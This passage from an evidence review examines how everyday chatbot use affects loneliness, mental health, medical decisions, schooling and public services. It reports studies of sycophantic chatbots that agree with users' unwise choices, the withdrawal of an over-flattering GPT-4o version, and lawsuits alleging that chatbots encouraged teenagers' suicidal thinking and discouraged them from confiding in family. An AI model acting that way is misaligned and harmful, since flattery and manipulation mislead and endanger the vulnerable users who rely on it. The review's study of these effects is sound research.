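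Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the less lonely one would come from the two-week group about 53% of the time, instead of 50%. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact. Stopping had no clear effect on mood or working time.

The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical things, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so the trial is mainly evidence about everyday use, not companionship. Some people said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. Such questions can start a conversation, which a chatbot's answer makes unnecessary. In the two-week group, 42% said their social lives had improved, 42% described little or no change, and 9% said things had got worse or gave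 a mixed account.

There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel closer to other people and answered accordingly. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the busiest and most sociable people left the one-day group, those who remained would look lonelier, although adjusting for dropout gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, more than a quarter of users refused $150 to give up chatbots for a month, and such people might have reacted differently.

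Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although the groups' recorded ChatGPT use no longer clearly differed. Perhaps people had restarted friendships that lasted. The result could also reflect what participants thought the experiment was supposed to do for them. It deserves more weight than the studies of heavy users, but the effect is small and another team should try to reproduce it.

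### Flattery and attachment

A chatbot that always agrees with its user can make contact with other people feel less satisfying. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, who discussed personal decisions with a flattering, neutral or critical chatbot. At the end, people who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (an effect size of 0.20), but they didn't spend less time with other people.

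The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, and told the model to agree, so a normal chatbot would probably have a weaker effect. But in another of their experiments, 55% of people who tried all three styles chose to continue with the flattering one. They liked it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, though they didn't especially value its advice. A company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate reactions could therefore make it flattering without intending to.

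The trial by Kirk and colleagues found that people can grow more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. The warm chatbot's lead in engagement ratings fell from 11 points out of 100 to 4 over the month, but its users felt sadder when conversations ended. Nearly a quarter of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The pattern is based on people's own ratings and isn't a diagnosis of addiction. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical model released in 2025 was closer to that level of warmth than to any other tested.

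### Programs built for therapy

The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots used as treatment. In the best-known trial, researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on simulated therapy sessions, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use it immediately and the rest to wait eight weeks. After four weeks, depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 in the waiting group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

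The 3.5-point difference is the best estimate of Therabot's effect. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway. Even 3.5 points may be too high, because people who know they will get treatment later may put off seeking other help.

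Therabot also had human supervision. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. At a similar rate, a service with a million similar patients would need more than 100,000 safety interventions. A company that offered the same chatbot without the staff would be offering a different treatment from the one tested.

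It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from designing a chatbot for therapy. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced scores on one depression questionnaire by similar amounts compared with doing nothing (effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44). Neither clearly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression measure. The trial was small, and only 39% of the therapy app group completed every session, so it could easily have missed a difference between the two chatbots. It also had no group that spent the same time on something else, such as keeping a diary.

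The most useful trials compare a chatbot with real treatment. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in which distressed university students had lower anxiety after using an AI program than after face-to-face group therapy. Group therapy is a tougher comparison than a waiting list, though individual therapy might have worked better than either the program or the group.

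### How a tiny share becomes a million people

The trials are far too small to measure rare, serious harms. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm, a trial with 1,000 people would probably contain no cases. The main evidence on such harms comes from companies' records and from the courts.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of a crisis or an unhealthy attachment. The last column below multiplies each share by 800 million, roughly the number of weekly users at the time.

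| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. In official surveys, about 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with 800 million users will have many in distress. Some may be safer because they told a chatbot, which urged them to call a helpline. Judging whether ChatGPT helps or harms these users requires knowing how many would have been better or worse off without it, which OpenAI's estimates don't measure.

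The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. If a program wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 as suicidal, that would produce 800,000 false alarms, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. It would also miss anyone who hid their intentions. But even if the true number were only 400,000 and the chatbot responded badly to 1% of them, that would be 4,000 people in a week.

Bereaved families have taken some of the worst cases to court. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.ai and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot character. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California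 sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025.

Lawsuits can't show how common such harm is, and their allegations are not proof. But they can reveal how a chatbot behaved over months of conversation with a suicidal teenager, which no experiment has tested or could ethically test.

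### What companies and lawmakers have done

OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model flattered users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It later added parental controls and trained its models with advice from more than 170 clinicians. In its own tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%. These results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately tested hard cases. Character.ai went further and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

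New York and California were the first American states to regulate companion chatbots specifically. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and also requires a procedure for suicidal users. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. The California law also allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

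The reminders probably won't reach many people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. They may help someone who talks to a companion all night, but they don't address flattery in a ten-minute conversation. California's protections for children also depend on the company knowing a user's age. The duty to respond to suicidal users seems more valuable, because it applies when a bad answer could do the most harm.

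Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. The ban protects patients from untested products, but it could also keep a program like Therabot from people who would otherwise get no treatment.

### A friend, a waiting list or an empty evening

Whether chatbot companionship helps depends heavily on what it replaces. Someone with depression who faces a three-month wait for a therapist has a good reason to try a tested program, because the trials compared using a program with something very close to that wait. There is much less reason to confide in a chatbot when a friend is available to talk.

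Whether the chatbot helps the widower could depend on how many calls with his daughter it replaces. Suppose he talks to it on 20 evenings a month. An evening with the chatbot is worth 1 point more to him than an empty evening, and a call with his daughter is worth 6 points more. If the chatbot replaces 18 empty evenings and two calls, he gains 18 points and loses 10, so he is better off. If it replaces 16 empty evenings and four calls, he gains 16 points and loses 20, so he is worse off. His daughter also loses out when they talk less, which these totals don't include.

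The people with the fewest alternatives might benefit most, but the evidence on them is poor. UBC quotes Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, as saying that companions could be valuable for isolated people such as elderly adults. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials on loneliness with 190 participants in total, and some of the technology was robotic. The results are compatible with either a huge benefit or a large harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions. But loneliness may be why they turned to companions, so the finding justifies running a trial with such people before warning them off.

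Most users notice no effect either way. In a Pew Research Center survey, nearly three-quarters of chatbot users said that chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness. Among all American adults, 8% said chatbots help their happiness and 5% said they hurt it, or roughly 21 million and 13 million people. For relationships, 6% said they help and 7% said they hurt. But these figures cover all uses of chatbots, and only 4% of adults use one for company. People are also bad at judging what friendships they might have had without a chatbot.

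The case for benefit is therefore strongest for adults who use a tested, supervised therapy program instead of waiting for treatment, and for people who want brief relief on an evening they would otherwise spend alone. Nobody knows what years of daily companionship do, particularly to children, because the randomised trials have lasted weeks and mostly recruited adults. The large French trial of chatbots and loneliness should help because it includes a group without daily chatbot conversations, which the British trial and the MIT and OpenAI trial both lacked.

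## Has everyday AI help improved health, schooling and public services?

Everyday AI help has raised pupils' test results in some carefully designed programmes and improved clinicians' decisions at a network of Kenyan clinics. But a large trial at the same clinics found no clear effect on whether patients' treatment worked. Members of the public judged medical problems no better with a chatbot than without one. The evidence on government offices is mostly civil servants' own estimates of the time they saved.

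Patients' recovery and pupils' learning are stricter tests of a chatbot than user satisfaction, because more has to go right. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice about a child's fever in 90% of conversations, parents understand sound advice 70% of the time, and 80% of those who understand it act on it. About half of the conversations then lead to the right action. If half of those parents would have done the same after a web search, the chatbot changed what parents did in only about a quarter of cases, though nearly all of them might say it helped.

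### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

People often consult chatbots when good advice could still change what they do. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41%, or about 13% of all adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

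*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on such decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and where to seek help, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

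About 43% of answers on where to seek help were right, with no clear difference between people with and without a chatbot. Chatbot users named a relevant condition less often, in no more than 34.5% of their answers, compared with about 47% for people without a chatbot (estimated from the reported odds).

The models had the relevant medical knowledge, but the table shows how it failed to reach users. The first two rows are averages across the three models.

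| Stage | Answers or conversations with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole case by itself | 95% |
| Model talks to a participant | 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | 34.5% at most |

The first loss happened largely because people left out information they needed to give. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never mentioned further symptoms.

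The second loss happened because people couldn't tell which suggestions were good. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

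The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes Ethan Goh of Stanford University, who points out that people may talk differently about their own health than about made-up cases. Someone with a real headache can check whether her neck is stiff, and has more reason to read the answer carefully. She may also be frightened or in pain. Choosing the right place to get care matters more than naming the condition, and the chatbots had no measurable effect on that choice. The experiment suggests that using a 2024 chatbot instead of searching the web made little difference to what people would do.

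### Would newer models do better?

Current models know more medicine than those in the experiment, but that alone would not have helped much, since the older models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time. A newer model would help if it asked for the missing symptoms and made its main recommendation hard to overlook. Current models seem likely to do both better, but no published study seems to have repeated the experiment with people using 2026 models. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, by the same researchers, says that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

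Those studies test *triage*, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. For example, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for a life-threatening complication of diabetes. *CARE-Bench* reports that the tool also recommended unnecessary care in 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

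Some of these failures come from how researchers ask the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on similar cases. When the models received messages like those a patient might write and could answer freely instead of choosing one of four letters, their average accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, which still left many mistakes.

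Neither test involved real patients, and the first experiment gives a reason to include them. Bean and colleagues also ran their cases with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients got better results than the human participants, and their scores did not reliably predict which cases people would find hard. A chatbot could therefore pass a simulated test and still confuse real users.

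### Using advice that others would forbid

In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 30% of Americans had sought health advice from AI, but 54% said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even if it doesn't include a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan. Only 27% said they should be.

These could be mostly different people, because 30% and 54% add up to less than 100%. But only 42% said that they had never got health advice from AI and wouldn't consider it, so at least 12% of adults (54% minus 42%) would forbid something that they have done, might do or aren't sure about. Perhaps they trust themselves to spot bad advice but worry that other people can't.

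The other items in the question may also have made people stricter. They included sexual images of children and instructions for making weapons, which almost everyone wanted to ban. But that can't be the whole explanation, because more people would allow investment advice (39%) than forbid it (34%).

The experiment with the public provides little support for banning chatbots from giving medical information. If chatbots refused to discuss symptoms, many people would search the web instead, and the participants who did that chose the right place to go for care about as often as those who used chatbots. A ban would also stop a carer from asking a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. The case is stronger for strictly testing how chatbots handle emergencies, where a falsely reassuring answer can do the most harm.

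### Giving the help to the clinician

An AI assistant for clinicians avoids one of these problems, since a trained person describes the case and judges the advice. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested such an assistant at scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, and must treat anything from a rash to malaria.

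The assistant, AI Consult, runs in the background on GPT-4o. Each time an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, the model checks it and shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for a warning the officer must read before continuing. The officer always makes the final decision.

An early evaluation by Penda and OpenAI was encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed patients' records found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among officers with the tool. That means one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these officers' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could easily be due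 to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial whose main measure was patients' outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Experts who reviewed a sample of records were more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

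Adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers reversed the estimate, to 23% lower odds of failure with AI. The adjustment could matter because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients but only 401 of the other group's, so any clinic with unusually sick patients could distort the raw figures. The margin of error on the adjusted estimate runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool might do anything from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one.

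Better decisions may have made little visible difference because only 2% of patients had a treatment failure. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researcher Alastair Denniston explains that many common illnesses get better without much treatment. Trials that measured hospital admissions or deaths, which are rarer still, might need more than 100,000 patients.

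Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified only 28% of the time. Some of the refusals may have been wiser than they looked, because only the officers had seen the patients. Still, a newer model that gave better advice would also have the problem of officers not following it.

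A small benefit could be worth having because the model costs so little to run. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the cost at about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. If the trial's central estimate of five failures prevented per 1,000 patients is right, the model would cost $8 for each failure prevented. That excludes the cost of building the tool and supporting the staff who use it.

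### When a chatbot does the homework

In schools, it is unusually easy to distinguish help with a task from the outcome that matters, because a pupil can get every practice problem right with a chatbot and learn nothing. In the best-known experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some pupils used an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some used a tutor built on the same model, and the rest had only their books and notes.

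The tutor had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer, and teachers had supplied the correct solutions and common mistakes. Pupils scored 48% higher in practice with the ordinary chatbot, and 127% higher with the tutor, than with books alone. In the exam, however, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, as Rinehart told the Senate's banking committee. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but pupils who had used it did no better in the exam than those who had used their books.

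Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem. GPT-4 made many mistakes in mathematics in 2023. Current models make far fewer, which should help pupils who read the explanations but also gives pupils more reason to copy the answers. The exams came soon after practice, so the experiment doesn't show what pupils remembered months later.

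Another way to keep pupils thinking is to withhold the chatbot until they have tried to answer. Rinehart describes research by Kim and colleagues on 18,904 students using a learning platform, where an AI tutor explained mistakes and answered questions only after a student had submitted an answer, so students couldn't simply copy. Students with the tutor completed 36% more mathematics problems, and their rate of correct answers rose by 3.6%. Weaker students gained most. These results come from the platform, not from an independent exam.

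In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a programme that combined after-school English sessions, teacher guidance and Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. They offered the six-week programme to a random selection of first-year senior secondary pupils. Those pupils' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who weren't offered it, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile.

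The other pupils got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra hours and the teachers' attention. The researchers equate the gains on their full test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That sounds like a huge gain partly because pupils in such schools normally progress slowly. A comparison with six weeks of after-school English without a chatbot would be more useful to an education ministry, which could spend the same money on either.

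### Minutes saved in the British civil service

Two British government evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot seem to disagree. In late 2024, about 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations tried it for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which the government presented as a success. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot with 1,000 licences over much the same period, and its evaluation found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive.

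Both results can be right because the two studies measured different things. The larger trial relied on people's own estimates of how much time they had saved. The department also surveyed its staff, and 72% were satisfied with Copilot, but it then looked for signs that the saved time led to more or better work, and watched a small number of people do set tasks with and without the tool.

| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
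|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | faster | better |
| Writing emails | very slightly faster | better |
| Making slides | faster | worse |
| Analysing data in Excel | slower | worse |

A user who mostly summarised reports could truthfully report a saving even if a colleague who analysed data had none. The Excel result is out of date, as current assistants are much better at data analysis than those of 2024. The difference between tasks matters more, because averaging everyone's estimates hides it.

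The department's usage records also make large savings hard to believe, at least for its own staff. The average user took 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or just over one a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to add up to 26 minutes a day. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but rewording an email wouldn't. Still, in the private-sector trial that recorded computer use, time spent on email fell by about 16 minutes per working day, averaged across everyone with a licence, so some real saving is plausible.

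The department's finding doesn't establish that Copilot fails to raise productivity. Measuring productivity was not a main aim, and the department collected little data on it. Most of the users were volunteers, and three months is a short time for an office to change how it works.

If all 20,000 people in the larger trial really saved 26 minutes a day, the total would be almost 8,700 hours, roughly the daily working time of 1,200 people. Whether the public gained anything depends on what they did with those hours. A benefits office could find out by giving the tool to a random half of its teams, then comparing how long claimants wait and how often tribunals overturn decisions between the two groups. Neither evaluation measured outcomes like these.

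Rinehart reports on an experiment in which Slovakia's central bank gave randomly selected staff access to generative AI, after classifying the tasks in their jobs. The tool helped most with non-routine work, which calls for judgement and new ideas. This is better evidence than self-reported time savings, but it covers the staff's work, not its effect on the public.

### Advice for citizens and small businesses

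Evaluations of advice services also tend not to measure what happens to clients. The British charity Citizens Advice has tried an assistant called Caddy, which drafts answers for its advisers and sends them to a supervisor to check. Early results suggested that advisers could respond about twice as fast. Shorter waits are valuable in themselves, but the results don't show whether more clients kept their homes or received the benefits they were owed.

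New York City gave the public direct access to its official chatbot for business owners. In 2024, reporters from The Markup found that it was telling owners they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The reporters chose the questions, so their tests don't show how often the chatbot was wrong or whether anyone followed its advice. But owners have good reason to trust an answer from the city, and workers would have lost part of their tips if their employers had acted on this one.

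In the Kenyan trial of AI advice for small businesses, struggling businesses did worse with the assistant. A survey of how useful owners found it could easily have missed this.

### Why some programmes work

The better programmes required less effort from users. Penda's first version of its assistant gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The second version checked every visit automatically. Penda also found that if the check ran only once the patient had left for the pharmacy, the officer had often already explained the treatment and was reluctant to change it. Penda solved this timing problem, which a more knowledgeable model would not have fixed, by running the check as soon as the officer finished typing.

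Even very short training for users also helps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomly assigned 2,113 people in China to consult a health chatbot with or without short lessons beforehand. The lessons included videos of 30 seconds or less and covered matters such as how to start the conversation. Reviewers who read the conversations rated people's awareness of their health needs at 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People over 40 gained about twice as much as younger people. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that it was better than a doctor or a web search. But it suggests that some of the failures in the British experiment are preventable.

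Organisations need time to learn as well. Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult had a larger effect once Penda began actively encouraging officers to use it. The officers also seem to have learned from the warnings, since the share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

The evidence on supervision is more mixed. In a small British trial by Google DeepMind and the learning company Eedi in 2025, human tutors checked every message that an AI tutor wrote to pupils. These pupils were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a problem on the next topic than those taught by human tutors alone, but the estimate is uncertain because the trial had only 165 pupils. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the messages with little or no change, so supervision took some of their time, but they didn't have to write the lessons themselves.

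For simpler jobs, a supervisor may add nothing. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Some patients described their symptoms to a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, some did so with a staff member's help, and some saw the specialist as usual. The chatbot sent the specialist a summary. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it. Help from staff made no clear difference. The specialist checks the chatbot's work in any case, by reading the summary and then meeting the patient.

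Allowing for extra reading time, doctors saved about a minute per patient, while each patient spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot. That is worthwhile if the patient would otherwise have spent the time in a waiting room. The doctors who took part also saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues who didn't, although more efficient doctors may have been more willing to join. The trial did not measure whether patients got better.

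The results also depend on what alternatives people had. Without the chatbot, the specialists in China received a note with only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been an improvement. The Nigerian pupils would have had no after-school lesson. The British public, however, had search engines. Penda had already used simpler software and other quality improvements to raise its officers' compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A clinic without such a programme would have more to gain from the same assistant, but it may lack the electronic records the assistant needs.

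## Can chatbots be good for each user and bad for society?

A chatbot could help everyone who uses it and still leave society worse off, either because each use harms someone else or because people use it mainly to keep up with one another. Many Americans seem to expect something like this from AI. In February 2026, 49% of adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots, and 30% said that chatbots helped their productivity. But only 16% expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected it to be bad.

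The evidence that everyday use does more harm than good is weak. Some evidence suggests that parents who buy AI for their teenagers are competing with one another in a harmful way, and at least one large website has lost many of the public questions and answers that chatbots learned from. An ordinary person's text prompts use very little electricity. Benefits to people other than the user are plausible, but few researchers have measured them.

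### Why people who use AI expect it to do harm

People who don't use chatbots don't seem to make up most of those who expect harm, which would have been an easy explanation for Pew's figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, gives separate results for heavy users, light users and non-users. Heavy users had used or interacted with AI many times or almost daily in the past month.

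| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the United States | 29% | 14% | 9% |
| Bad for the United States | 29% | 40% | 54% |
| Bad for education and skills | 31% | 42% | 49% |
| Bad for the environment | 46% | 47% | 54% |
| Bad for jobs | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| Bad for privacy and data security | 69% | 69% | 68% |

Non-users are the most pessimistic group, but they make up only about a fifth of adults. Weighting each group's answers by its size shows that roughly seven in ten people who expected harm had used AI in the past month.

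Heavy users are more positive about AI's overall effect, perhaps because using it changed their minds or because people who like AI use it more. But they are just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy as people who never use it. Finding a chatbot helpful with a spreadsheet may give someone almost no evidence about what will happen to other people's jobs.

Fear of more powerful AI could explain part of the gap, since Pew asked about productivity now and society over 20 years, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Gallup asked about AI in the present tense, and 39% of adults said that it does more harm than good, compared with 9% who said the opposite (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Most of the others said it does equal amounts of each. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, people who rated AI's risks as high gave their main reason in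 their own words. The most common was the loss of human abilities and connections (27%), ahead of inaccurate information (18%) and concerns about people's ability to control AI (17%).

People also worry less about AI's effect on themselves than on society. In Pew's February survey, 31% expected AI to be bad for them personally, while 40% expected it to be bad for society. The difference is larger for jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. These answers are consistent, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, nearly everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs while most people correctly expected to keep theirs.

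The polls can therefore show that the gap exists among users, that it isn't only about the distant future, and that people expect much of the harm to fall on others. But they can't measure how much each worry contributes or separate views of chatbots from views of other kinds of AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction, while other answers ranged from search engines to scams. A pollster could learn more by asking a random half of respondents about AI in general and the other half about people using chatbots for everyday tasks today.

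### How people get trapped by a product they use

In a *collective trap*, people would pay to keep a product because others have it, but would prefer that nobody had it. Suppose everyone on a student's campus uses TikTok. She is $3 a month worse off than if nobody used it, because it wastes her time. If she alone quit, she would be $10 a month worse off than if nobody used it, because she would miss jokes and invitations. She would want at least $7 a month to quit, so an economist who asked for her price would record a benefit of $7. But she would also pay up to $3 a month for TikTok to disappear.

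Bursztyn and colleagues tested for such a trap in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student how much money they would want to quit TikTok or Instagram for four weeks if they quit alone, and how much if all the other participating students at their university were also being paid to quit. They then asked how much the student would pay, or want to receive, to have all participants, including themselves, quit together. The choices could have real consequences, because the researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students.

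| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would want this much to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Users would want this much to quit if the others were quitting | $40 | $36 |
| Users would *pay* this much for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Non-users would pay this much for everyone to quit | $67 | $39 |
| Users who would be better off if nobody had it | 64% | 48% |

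The first row gives the usual measure of consumer surplus, which suggests that the platforms are valuable. The third row reverses that conclusion for the same people. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives slightly smaller TikTok figures for the three questions ($55, $39 and $24), but the pattern is the same.

The researchers asked the same questions about map apps to check whether students just disliked big technology companies or liked the idea of getting their classmates off their phones. Students still placed a large positive value on map apps when asked about everyone losing them, so the method doesn't make every product look like a trap. One weakness is that students thought the mass deactivation of Instagram was only about 45% likely. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubt probably doesn't explain the result.

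### Are chatbots a trap too?

No one seems to have published a study of all three questions about chatbots. Bursztyn and colleagues came closest with the experiment mentioned earlier as evidence that fear of falling behind raises valuations. In its main version, 993 American parents bid for a three-month AI subscription for a teenager, worth $60. They bid separately for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average bid rose by $1.83 for every ten extra percentage points, or about $11 from the lowest share to the highest.

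The researchers also told a random half of the parents about the Turkish experiment in which pupils did worse in a mathematics exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on cognitive skills. It barely changed what they would pay, but it made them more likely to say they would prefer that no student could use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

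People in a trap behave this way, but that doesn't prove that the parents were in one. The question about removing AI from all students involved no money, so it doesn't show how strongly parents felt. The results also cover only schoolwork, where pupils compete for grades and places. Parents may have bid more because other families' use convinced them that AI was good. The researchers tested this by checking whether support for a ban fell when parents heard that more teenagers used AI. It didn't fall in a check with only 200 participants or in a larger one with 674.

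TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. Among people aged 18 to 24, who tend to use it a lot, 55% said so. But "generative AI" includes faked videos and automated spam, so someone could want to abolish it and still wish she could keep using a chatbot for recipes. The poll also doesn't show how many of the people who would abolish it use it themselves.

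Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, have registered an experiment in which students choose between imaginary chatbots. It should show which features a student values, but not whether students would be better off if none of them had a chatbot.

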